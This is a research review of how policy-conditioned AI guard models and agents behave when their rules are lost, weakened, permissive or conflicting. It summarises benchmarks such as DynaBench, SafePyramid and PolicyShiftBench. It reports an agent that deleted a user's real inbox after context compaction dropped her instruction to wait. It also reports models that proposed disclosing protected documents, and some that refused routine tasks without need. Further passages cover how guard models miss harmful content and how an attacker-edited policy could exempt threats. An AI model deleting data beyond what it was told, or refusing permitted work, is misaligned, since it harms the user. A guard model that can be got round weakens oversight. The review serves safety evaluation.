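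Facebook lost part of its internal policy guidance in 2018 and did not notice until 2021, according to *Öcalan's isolation*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's moderation decisions. The guidance, written in 2017, allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people Facebook had designated as dangerous. Facebook failed to transfer it when moving to a new review system. Moderators later removed an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and Facebook found the missing guidance only while preparing its response to the user's appeal. A copy had survived in a training annex, where moderators had difficulty finding it.

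Facebook told the Board that it could not work out how many posts it had wrongly removed over the three years. Facebook restored the guidance after the ruling, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*. The Board wanted Meta to check whether wrongful removals had ended up in the training data for its classifiers. Meta declined, saying the guidance did not directly contribute to automated enforcement, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

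Facebook had lost an exception, which made moderation too strict and gave users whose posts were wrongly removed a reason to appeal. If it had lost a prohibition instead, harmful posts would have stayed up and the people who posted them would have had no reason to complain, so the loss could have taken even longer to discover.

Software can also lose an instruction in the middle of a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but then deleted her real inbox. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the conversation to save space, and that this dropped her original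 instruction.

### Policy-carriage integrity

Yue's agent lost a rule during assembly, the step that Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, examines. An agent on a long task usually works from a shortened version of its history:

action = M(E(H)),

where H is the full history, E is the software that selects and shortens it, and M is the model. *Policy-carriage integrity* means that every trusted policy that could apply to the agent's next action reaches the model present, sound and correctly bound. A policy is sound if the version in the prompt permits nothing that the original forbids. It is correctly bound if it still governs the same people, actions, objects and conditions. The software must build the prompt before the agent chooses an action, so it has to include the policies for every action the agent might take.

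Santos-Grueiro identifies three ways this can fail. The paper's main example is an agent that is allowed to delete release files only if a verification check succeeds. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the children's site.

| Failure | What happens to the agent's rule | Equivalent for the children's site |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | It is missing from the prompt | The blade rule is missing |
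| Semantic weakening | A summary says to clean up files "when appropriate" | A summary bans only "dangerous" posts about blades |
| Misbinding | The wording survives but now applies to a different set of files | The blade rule now appears to cover only one section of the site |

A summary can also make a rule stricter than the original. Santos-Grueiro counts this separately, as a loss of usefulness, because a stricter rule permits nothing new. Facebook's missing guidance is an example. This is still a serious error for a moderation service, which would remove posts that the operator meant to allow.

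To measure eviction and weakening, Santos-Grueiro replayed records of two agent frameworks at work. AutoGen supplied 1,672 snapshots from 90 customer-service tasks, and OpenHands supplied 324 from five software-repair jobs. Each snapshot came from the moment before the agent called its model. The replay used a measure of pressure,

ρ = tokens of other material competing for space / tokens of space available for it,

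where the space available is what remains after setting aside room for the active policies, fixed instructions and the model's answer. Above ρ = 1, the material no longer fits.

Pressure in the original records stayed far below that point, peaking at 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro therefore raised it artificially to between 0.5 and 3, and compared putting the policy in a protected system message with putting it in an ordinary message early in the history. The table shows how often the policy survived intact.

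| Framework and how it shortens history | Where the policy was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the start and end | Ordinary message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Ordinary message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
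| OpenHands, drops older messages | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every loss was an eviction except in the last row, where the policy survived in a weakened form. Two other settings put no limit on the history and kept the policy only by exceeding the space allowed. The results show how much placement matters under pressure, but not how often real agents lose a policy, because the pressure was artificial and nobody knows how often developers put rules in ordinary messages.

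A protected position does not help if the policies are too long for the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 such cases. Software that tried to copy in every active policy word for word went ahead with an incomplete set in 25 of them, without warning. Extra space reduced that to 20. Checking the length first and refusing to run if the policies did not fit reduced it to zero, but stopped work in 25 cases.

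The last experiment tested whether a lost policy led to harmful behaviour. Five models completed 90 trials in total, each with a routine request and a tool that could do something forbidden. Losing the policy did not by itself lead any model to propose an unsafe action. The models finished the task safely in 60 trials, gave malformed answers in 21 and refused unnecessarily in nine.

The result of 0 in 90 is less reassuring than it looks, because the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the trials. If a lost policy caused an unsafe proposal one time in seven, 20 independent trials would still produce none about 5% of the time. In all 90 trials, the tool descriptions also contained hints about what the policy required. When Santos-Grueiro removed the policy by hand in separate tests, some models did propose disclosing documents they should have protected. Those tests are weaker evidence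 about cause, because the assembly software did not stay the same throughout. Yue's inbox is a single case, but it suggests that losing an instruction can do real damage when little else in the prompt restrains the agent.

### How much of this applies to a classifier?

Santos-Grueiro tested agents, so any conclusion about classifiers is an inference. The placement results probably carry over best, because they describe what the software that assembled the prompt did before any model read it. The same kind of software could assemble the prompt for a guard model that checks a long conversation or record of an agent's actions, and it could drop or weaken the policy if the operator put it in an early message.

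A classifier that judges one short post at a time is less exposed, because its software can insert the full policy afresh for every post and no growing history crowds it out. The system message that carries gpt-oss-safeguard's policy corresponds to the protected position in the replay, but the protection still depends on the operator's software trimming other text first. People who write posts normally have no access to the policy, but their text can take up space the policy needs. This can also happen without an attacker, when a conversation runs long.

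Misbinding could happen when a company runs one classifier for many customers and attaches the wrong customer's rules to a post. Santos-Grueiro found less evidence for misbinding than for the other two failures, so this risk is more speculative.

The finding of no unsafe actions is the least likely to apply to policy-conditioned classifiers. An agent that loses a rule still has a task, tools and its general safety training, and it can finish the task without doing anything forbidden. A classifier has much less to guide it without its policy, and the models Li and colleagues tested mostly answered "safe" when given none.

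### Research that assumes the policy is right

Most security research on AI agents examines whether software enforces a policy and assumes the policy itself is good. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement method in them assumed an honest, competent policy author. None of the papers examined a policy that was too permissive by mistake, that contradicted itself, or that gave broad permissions because narrower ones were more work.

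Rashidi argues that such mistakes could cause at least as much harm as weak enforcement. The review's main support for this is a study of 1,709 lists of banned commands that developers had published on GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. Real developers do write rules with gaps, then, but the study tested bypasses of command lists, so its figures are not an error rate for written moderation policies. The review is also limited to coding agents, its search was not exhaustive, and Rashidi notes that relevant work may exist outside the 39 papers. Li and colleagues' rule-deletion test on guard models adds a little more evidence, but it measures the effect of a missing rule, not how often policy writers forget one.

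*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about its trust assumptions. It describes a Google research system in which one language model writes a policy for each task an agent receives, and separate software checks every action against that policy. The design is based on the principle that a policy under an adversary's control is "equivalent to no policy at all".

Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker may have complete control of the agent's model. Even then, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. But those results depend on several other parts of the system being sound:

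- The model that writes the policy follows its instructions, provided that it receives no malicious text.
- The request really comes from the user.
- The agent's tools behave as their documentation describes.
- Nobody can get around the software that checks each action.

Sapien's policy-writing model reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, because it may not be able to resist malicious text. Sapien also does not correct the user's mistakes. A vague request produces a broad policy that might permit harmful actions, and a request to delete the wrong file produces a policy that allows the deletion. The system therefore protects much better against an attacker who arrives during the task than against an honest mistake in the original request.

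The principle fits Sapien well because its policies list what an agent may do, so an attacker who wrote one could permit everything. With a classifier, a policy controlled by an attacker could be worse than no policy. The attacker could exempt one person's threats and leave every other rule in place, so routine checks would still look normal. The attacker could also make the classifier flag harmless posts they wanted removed. Losing the whole policy would tend to change many verdicts at once, which gives the operator a better chance of noticing.

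## What happens when the policy is missing or allows harmful content?

The policy given to a classifier can omit a rule or allow content the operator meant to ban. How much harmful content then gets through depends on how closely the classifier follows the policy and how strongly its training inclines it to flag such content anyway.

### Four kinds of permissive policy

A permissive policy allows content that a reasonable deployer would want blocked. The table shows four ways this could happen on the children's site, whose intended rules ban threats and any post about handling blades. The two posts in the table are the question about sharpening a chef's knife and the threat to a neighbour.

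| Kind of policy | What the classifier receives | Correct verdict on the sharpening question | Correct verdict on the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | Both rules | Violation | Violation |
| Empty policy | No rules | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deleted rule | Only the ban on threats | Allowed | Violation |
| Narrowed definition | Both rules, but "blade" now means only a sword or dagger | Allowed | Violation |
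| Explicit permission | A rule allowing all posts about knives, including threats | Allowed | Allowed |

As before, a classifier's output is "correct" if it follows the supplied policy. An empty policy prohibits nothing, so a model that follows it should allow all content, as Llama Guard's training rule also implies.

When the policy is empty, an error would arguably be more informative than "safe", because the classifier has no rules to apply. But Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have only two possible verdicts, and neither means "no policy received". An operator could define a third answer for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the definition would be in the same system message as the policy, so both could be lost together.

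The four kinds also differ in how much information they give the model. After a deletion, the policy no longer mentions the harmful content, whereas a narrowed definition or an explicit permission gives the model text that supports passing it. In the one guard model tested on both deletion and permission, permission changed far fewer verdicts, even though it would seem more likely to change them.

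### Removing the whole policy

In the test described earlier, on a modified version of DynaBench, Li and colleagues found that F1 fell below 6% when they removed the whole policy. With the policy in place, F1 had been 26.9% for Qwen3-4B, 55.1% for the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length, and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B.

An F1 of 6% means the models caught almost no violations. If every flag they raised was right, their recall was about 3%, or 31 of every 1,000 violations. If only half the flags were right, they caught about 32 of every 1,000.

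These scores use the labels from the policy that Li and colleagues had removed. Almost all of the same verdicts were correct under the empty policy that the models actually received. An operator whose policy failed to load would see only a long run of "safe" verdicts.

An empty policy does not always stop a guard model from flagging content. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested LPG-4B, a guard model built by Li and colleagues, on 200 violations of rules in areas such as data protection and finance. They gave the model the relevant rule and four unrelated ones for each violation, and it flagged 182. When they removed all five rules, 81 of those 182 verdicts (44.5%) changed to "safe" and 101 stayed "unsafe", even though the model no longer had a rule to apply.

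### Deleting only the rule that applies

When a conversation had broken a rule in a DynaBench policy, Li and colleagues deleted only that rule. The policies have 13.8 rules on average, so about a dozen usually remained. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the reasoning version and 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

These are probably percentages of the violations that each model flagged under the full policy, provided that both tests used the same conversations. Li and colleagues call the denominator the "unsafe subset", which could also mean every violation. However, Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63.05% and F1 of 26.88% imply that it caught at most about 20% of violations under the full policy, so it cannot have changed its verdict on 64% of all violations. The 64% is also unlikely to include violations that the model had already passed, because those alone would make up about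 80% of all violations.

The table converts the results to counts. Its last two columns are estimates calculated from each model's accuracy and F1. They assume that 34% of the modified test cases were violations, because Li and colleagues relabelled 30% of DynaBench's 267 violations as safe after deleting the rules those cases broke.

| Model | Changed to "safe", per 1,000 flagged violations | Still flagged, per 1,000 flagged violations | Flagged under the full policy, per 1,000 violations | Still flagged after the deletion, per 1,000 violations |
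|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 640 | 360 | about 200 | about 70 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 820 | 180 | about 620 | about 110 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 360 | 640 | about 530 | about 340 |

With the full policy, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B caught the most violations. Its count also fell the most without the relevant rule, from about 620 to about 110. If an operator deleted the rule by accident, the classifier would miss around 510 harmful conversations that it would otherwise have stopped. DynaGuard-8B would still stop about 340 without the rule, but these would be false alarms if the operator had deleted it on purpose.

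### Why might unrelated rules keep a flag in place?

DynaGuard-8B passed nearly everything when it had no policy, but it flagged about a third of violations when only unrelated rules remained. This is odd, because no rule covered the content in either case.

The way the results are reported explains part of the puzzle. F1 covers the whole test set, whereas the rule-deletion percentages seem to cover only violations that a model had already flagged. On a common scale, Qwen3-4B still flagged about 70 violations per 1,000 after the deletion and probably no more than about 30 without any policy, which is a modest difference. The difference for DynaGuard-8B, about 340 versus about 30, needs another explanation.

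No experiment has established the cause. Three possibilities seem plausible, but all are conjecture:

- **A list of rules may prompt the model to look for a violation.** DynaGuard's training paired dialogues with rules, so an empty policy was probably unfamiliar, and "safe" may simply be its default answer.
- **The model may stretch a neighbouring rule.** If the children's site lost its blade rule, a classifier might decide that the ban on threats covered a post about how to hold a knife. A policy with a dozen remaining rules offers more chances for this.
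- **The conversation may look like a violation on its own.** A chatbot that ignores an instruction or makes an odd promise could seem to be breaking a rule even if the rule is missing.

Sadhu and colleagues provide some evidence for the last of these. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on part of DynaBench's test set and tested it on the rest, without showing it any policies. It reached an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set's violations evidently differ in vocabulary from its other conversations. But the same method did little better than chance when trained on DynaBench's separate training set, so a guard model may not have learned these differences.

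In their tests of LPG-4B, however, deleting only the relevant rule changed 44.5% of its verdicts to "safe", the same share as deleting all five rules, so the four unrelated rules made no measurable difference. Those rules came from other areas of regulation, which would have made them hard to apply to the same content, whereas the leftover rules in Li and colleagues' test came from the same policy as the deleted one. This difference fits the neighbouring-rule explanation but does not test it, because the models were also different.

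A verdict also contains less information than the score behind it, which may matter here. On DynaBench, LPG-4B's AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated policy and 0.913 with none, so a model's scores can separate violations from other conversations without any rules. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the policy took up space in the model's 1,024-token window and pushed out part of the conversation, so the result does not show that policies are harmful. A model might score violations at 0.3 and everything else at 0.1, and label them all "safe" at a threshold of 0.5. A list of unrelated rules might then raise all the scores and bring some violations over the threshold. Nobody has checked whether this happens in the models that Li and colleagues tested. Even if it does, that alone would not make the leftover flags a dependable baseline.

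### Narrowing a definition or loosening the wording

An operator can also let harmful content through by raising the level of harm that a rule requires. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where general-purpose models each judged 200 records of AI agents at work under a strict policy and a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but where the strict one might count "any violation", the lenient one would count only "clear and significant violations".

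| Model | Verdicts that changed | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of 516 changed verdicts, 515 moved in the direction of the lenient policy. Chance variation cannot explain this, because repeated runs with identical prompts disagreed in only 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons. The models, including the largest, GPT-5.6-sol, responded to the wording.

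It is less clear how many verdicts should have changed. The records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark with separate human labels for strict and lenient standards. In Weng and colleagues' main sample from ASSEBench, the two labels differed for half the records. If that was also true of these 200, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have become too lenient on at least 41 records, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 would have kept at least 36 verdicts that it should have changed.

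Smaller edits had much less effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced phrases such as "must not" with "should avoid", the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.5 percentage points below ordinary variation to 6.1 points above it. This suggests that softening a verb is less risky than raising the amount of harm required for a violation. The weakened summary of the blade rule described earlier raises that requirement by banning only "dangerous" posts.

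Some guard models learn to respond to narrower rules during training. For *SingGuard*, Ant Group narrowed rules or added exemptions, then relabeled the examples under the new text, so an example that was unsafe under the original rule could become safe. In SingGuard's slowest mode, it checks the rules one by one and should return "safe" only after finding that none applies. It averaged 74.15% accuracy on tests with changed rules, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. These averages combine loosened and tightened rules, so they do not show how often SingGuard accepts a rule that has become too lenient.

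### Replacing a ban with permission

Sadhu and colleagues also tested LPG-4B by replacing the rule that a case violated with one that allowed the same conduct. In one scenario, a bank may run reduced checks on a dormant personal account below $1,000 or a dormant institutional account below $5,000. Running reduced checks on a personal account holding $2,500 breaks this rule. The permissive version swaps the two limits, so the same checks become acceptable.

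LPG-4B changed only 13 of its 182 "unsafe" verdicts (7.1%) after the swap, compared with 81 when the rule was absent. The model seems able to find the relevant rule without applying it properly. When the original rule was present, LPG-4B correctly gave the rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. One possible explanation is that any rule on the same subject as the case makes the model more likely to flag it, even if the rule permits what happened.

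This test is demanding, though, because the permissive rule allows the conduct only implicitly. The model has to identify the type of account, find its limit and compare two numbers. Sadhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, sets of four cases, made by combining two rules with two scenarios. It never got all four right when it had to answer in a single token, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it did so in about 74% of a sample of 40 sets. LPG-4B's 7.1% may therefore reflect difficulty with the comparison more than resistance to permissive rules. An explicit sentence such as "all posts about knives are allowed" might change many more verdicts.

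Sadhu and colleagues say a detector has "rule blindness" when its verdicts do not depend on the stated rule, and they apply the term to every fast detector they tested. The term is too strong for LPG-4B, because deleting the rule changed nearly half of its verdicts.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers with five policies on 62 pairs of images. In each pair, one image contained something harmful and the other was an edited copy without it. The most permissive policy allows all speech, even if people find it offensive or shocking, and leaves incitement and targeted harassment to other policies. Human annotators labelled every image safe under this policy, so a model's accuracy is the share of images it classified as safe.

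Llama Guard passed 100% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 passed 44.9% and QwenGuard-7B, an image guard model, passed 16.1%. Llama Guard's score does not show that it followed the policy, because it also caught no violations under three of the other four policies, where its F1 was zero. The low scores do not show good judgment either, because half the images were copies edited to remove the harmful part, and QwenGuard-7B must have flagged many of those too. It also rejected a museum display of a gun under a policy that expressly allowed historical exhibits.

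### The same image under blocking and permitting policies

The policy shift score introduced earlier comes from PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark that Song and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 28 policies across seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and regulated goods. Each category has three to five policies for different settings, such as a family service or a medical reference site. Every prompt contains one policy from each category, and an image counts as unsafe if any of the seven blocks it.

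Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Software then applied each policy to those facts to produce the labels. For example, an image of someone brandishing a kitchen knife, with no injury, passes the general social-media policy on violence but breaks the one for schools and children. People who judged the test cases without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

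The policy shift score groups prompts that share an image and a risk category, then pairs each prompt that should be blocked with each one that should pass. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. For a single group, this is the same as

group score = (share of blocking prompts right) × (share of permitting prompts right).

Suppose the knife image appears in two prompts that block it and three that permit it. A model that gets both blocking prompts and one permitting prompt right answers 60% of the prompts correctly, but its group score is 1 × 1/3, or 33%. The final score is the average group score multiplied by 100.

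A model that always answers "unsafe" gets every blocking prompt right and every permitting prompt wrong, so its group score is zero. Its F1 can still be 67%, as in the earlier example, because half of PolicyShiftBench's cases are violations. A model that always answers "safe" also has a group score of zero, but its F1 is zero as well.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Average policy shift score |
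|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that reasons about images, had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but less than a tenth of GPT-5.4's policy shift score, apparently because it flagged most images whether or not the policy permitted them. Its accuracy and F1 on the half of the benchmark with more familiar policies imply that it flagged about 84% of the images that the policy blocked and about 80% of those that the policy permitted. Llama Guard 4 was also rigid, but it passed most images, including about seven in eight of those it should have blocked.

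A model that flagged half of all prompts at random would get both sides of a pair right a quarter of the time and score about 25. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 scored far below that, which suggests that they usually gave an image the same verdict under every policy. Even Gemini 3 Flash got both sides right only about half the time. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B on matched pairs like these, and it scored 72.1.

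The benchmark tests ordinary differences between products more than it tests dangerous policies. Its policies describe plausible services such as a lingerie shop, a news archive and a gaming platform. The loosest nudity policy, meant for creative communities, still bans any sexualised image of a child. Whether a model allows lingerie on a shopping site is weak evidence of whether it would follow a policy that permits serious harm. The benchmark also covers only still images and policies written mainly in English, so its scores may not carry over to text classifiers.

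### How would gpt-oss-safeguard respond?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of gpt-oss-safeguard under a deliberately permissive policy. OpenAI's own evaluations used policies meant to catch harmful content. A direct test would run the same harmful examples under a normal policy and a permissive one, then count how many verdicts changed.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) comes close in that it ran the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard under two policies, on robot instructions that implied some kind of harm. But the policies used the same harm categories as Llama Guard and WildGuard, another guard model, so neither was permissive. No run under either policy flagged any of the 51 instructions at one level of the test. An example from that level asks the robot to turn on a stove after explaining that a cat sits there every evening and will burn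 its paws. So harmful content can get past gpt-oss-safeguard under a normal policy, and an operator who saw it pass could not conclude that the policy was at fault.

The best available clue comes from other models that reason before answering. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B more likely to change its verdict when a rule was removed, and it helped Llama-3.1-8B apply rules whose limits had changed. Since gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons through its policy, it may be more likely than a faster classifier to pass harmful content when the policy permits it. But OpenAI's training may have given it a stronger prior against some harms, and only a direct test would show which effect is larger.

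## What happens when the rules conflict or carry exceptions?

Even a complete policy can be hard for a classifier to apply, because one rule can change what another requires. An *exception* lifts a rule in certain circumstances. For example, a ban on weapons might exempt kitchen knives. A *conditional rule* adds a requirement under a certain condition, so content that would normally be allowed becomes a violation. In both cases there is a correct answer if the policy makes clear when the exception or condition applies.

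In a *direct contradiction*, two rules require opposite verdicts on the same content and the policy doesn't specify which takes precedence, so there is no correct answer. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of conflicts in police policies, uses a strict test: two rules conflict only if the same officer in the same situation cannot obey both. Two rules that each require an officer to notify a different person don't conflict, because the officer can notify both. Some contradictions are really cases of *unstated priority*, where the policy's author knew which rule should take precedence but didn't write it down.

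Suppose the children's site rewrites its policy like this:

1. Posts about handling blades are not allowed.
2. Posts about cooking are allowed.
3. If a post is about a kitchen task, it must remind readers to ask an adult for help.

If someone posts the question about sharpening a chef's knife and holding it while chopping onions, and includes no reminder about adults, the classifier's verdict depends on how the policy ranks its rules.

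| Which rule wins | Verdict on the sharpening question |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 overrides rule 2 | Violation of rules 1 and 3 |
| Rule 2 overrides rule 1 but not rule 3 | Violation of rule 3 |
| Rule 2 overrides rules 1 and 3 | Allowed |

Software that enforces formal policies usually has a procedure for resolving conflicts between rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI systems, applies the rule with the highest assigned priority. If priorities are equal, "deny" beats "approve", which beats "allow". Any remaining tie goes to the more specific rule, and then the policy version decides. Under this system the children's site would block the post, because a ban beats a permission. A classifier given a policy in ordinary prose has no such procedure unless the policy includes one.

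Conflicts like this are easy to miss when reading a policy. Rules 1 and 2 clash only when a post involves both blades and cooking, so a reader who thinks of posts about whittling or boiling pasta may not notice the problem. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), a paper on software that routes requests to different models, uses the term "probable conflict" for two conditions that are both true for a meaningful share of real inputs. It also describes "shadowing", in which a lower-priority rule never takes effect because a higher-priority one covers everything it does. If the children's site ranked its blade ban first and then added a rule allowing butter knives, the new rule would have no effect.

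### SafePyramid's three levels

SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne published in June 2026, tests exceptions and conditional rules in detail. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies, making 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

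- **Independent rules.** The model can judge each rule by itself. Policies at this level have 16.1 rules on average, and about half are distractors that concern the same topic but do not apply to what happened.
- **Dependent rules.** The same rules appear again with exceptions and conditional rules added, for an average of 28.7.
- **Invented frameworks.** The rules, 33.0 on average, use fictional legal concepts that the policy defines. A model cannot fall back on what it already knows about privacy law, for example.

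In one conversation, a startup founder asks how to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. The table shows how three of the verdicts change at the second level.

| What the original rule forbids | Independent rules | Dependent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Giving steps for collecting sensitive voice data without asking users | Broken | Waived, because the user mentioned children. The chatbot breaks the replacement rule by not explaining how to get parents' consent. |
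| Offering anonymisation as a way to avoid consent | Broken | Waived, because the conversation had named a strict privacy law. The chatbot meets the replacement rule by warning that anonymisation is no substitute for consent. |
| Giving code without recommending a professional | Kept | Broken, because the user mentioned a tight deadline, which triggers a stricter rule about warnings. |

The chatbot breaks six rules at the first level and seven at the second, with only three in common. SafePyramid's exceptions generally replace one requirement with another. A model therefore has to notice that an exception applies, drop the original rule and check the replacement.

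Language models wrote the conversations and policies. For each policy, the three models that had not written it voted on which rules the conversation broke. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed. Some labels depend on fine distinctions. In the same conversation, the chatbot tells the founder that claims of authority "need verification", but it is still marked as breaking a rule that requires a warning about independent legal verification.

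### How well did the models do?

For a model given the whole policy, let V be the correct set of broken rules and W the set that the model lists. The exact-match score is the share of cases in which

W = V.

A single extra or missing rule makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers left out cases that a model refused to answer. In a second method, they asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, and then combined the answers.

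| Model | Method | Independent rules | Dependent rules | Invented frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
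| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These results date from mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out earlier that year, and both have successors. The two guard models came out in autumn 2025.

Exact match also gets harder as the policy gets longer, even if the model's accuracy per rule stays the same. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% and 35.3% are close to those figures, so its decline at the second level could come mostly from the longer list rather than from lower overall accuracy per rule.

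gpt-oss-safeguard-120b misjudged about one rule in a typical policy of 16 rules, but between three and seven in a typical policy of 29, where GPT-5.5 misjudged about one. These are estimates based on the average number of broken rules and the disagreement rate that Zhang and colleagues report. That rate is the number of rules the model wrongly added or missed, divided by the number of rules that were broken, listed by the model as broken, or both.

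Asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on dependent rules from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model can evidently apply many exceptions once someone has identified the relevant ones, so its main difficulty seems to be working out how the rules in a long policy affect one another. An operator could map these links in advance, but checking 29 rules separately means running the model 29 times for each conversation. An operator who failed to link an exception to its rule would also introduce an error that the classifier could not detect.

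More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with the harder policies. Raising its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting added 5.5 points on dependent rules and 14.5 on invented frameworks, on a more lenient score that gives credit for nearly correct lists. The extra effort made little difference on independent rules.

### Applying exceptions too readily

When rules depended on one another, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. In a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes on exceptions, Zhang and colleagues found that the most common kind, at 43%, was applying an exception whose conditions had not been met.

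In one example, a user asks a chatbot how to moderate videos of religious ceremonies that might involve child abuse. An exception waives one of the rules if the user is asking *exclusively* about the ethics of balancing religious freedom and child welfare. The user asks about this once but also asks for detailed moderation criteria, so the exception should not apply. GPT-5.5 focused on the ethical question and applied the exception.

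GPT-5.5 still listed the original rule as broken, so the misreading only added a violation to the list. The same misreading can do more damage if the model then drops the original rule. Suppose the children's site allowed posts about blades "only if the post is entirely about museum exhibits". A classifier that reacted to the word "museum" could let through a post that mentions a museum and then explains how to sharpen a dagger. Users could easily exploit this, since they can mention an exempt topic without having access to the policy.

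Conditional rules caused a different problem at the third level. GPT-5.5 often listed the conditional rule itself as broken, when the policy said to list the rule being made stricter. These false alarms rose from 2% of cases with dependent rules to 26% with invented frameworks. They matter to someone auditing the reasons for a verdict, but may not change whether the content is blocked.

A model can have a low exact-match score and still block most harmful conversations, because SafePyramid's conversations break between 5.5 and 6.8 rules on average, depending on the level, and finding any one of them is enough to block a conversation. The scores matter most when the next step depends on which rule was broken, such as whether a user receives a warning or loses an account.

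SafePyramid's exceptions also specify which rule they waive, so each case has a right answer. Real policies often leave this out, as the three-rule policy for the children's site does. SafePyramid does not test how a model handles rules that truly contradict each other.

### Newer guard models and several policies at once

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard (September 2026) on examples in which the record of an agent's actions stayed the same but an exception, threshold or other condition in the policy changed. They found that the 8-billion-parameter version identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases on a test set with policies of up to 100 rules, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. AdaGuard's accuracy was about the same, at 77.2%, on policies with 51 to 100 rules.

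AdaGuard's score is not comparable with SafePyramid's. Half of AdaGuard's test cases broke no rule, so a model that always answered "none" would score 50%. AdaGuard's precision and recall imply that it named exactly the rules that were broken in about 57% of the cases with a violation. Feng and colleagues also built the training and test examples the same way, which probably made the test easier for AdaGuard than for other models.

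Operators may also want one classifier to apply several separate policies, such as those on harassment and self-harm. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, each model received several policies together and had to judge the text correctly under every one. The larger safeguard model did so in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-5-thinking 43.2% and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b 32.5%.

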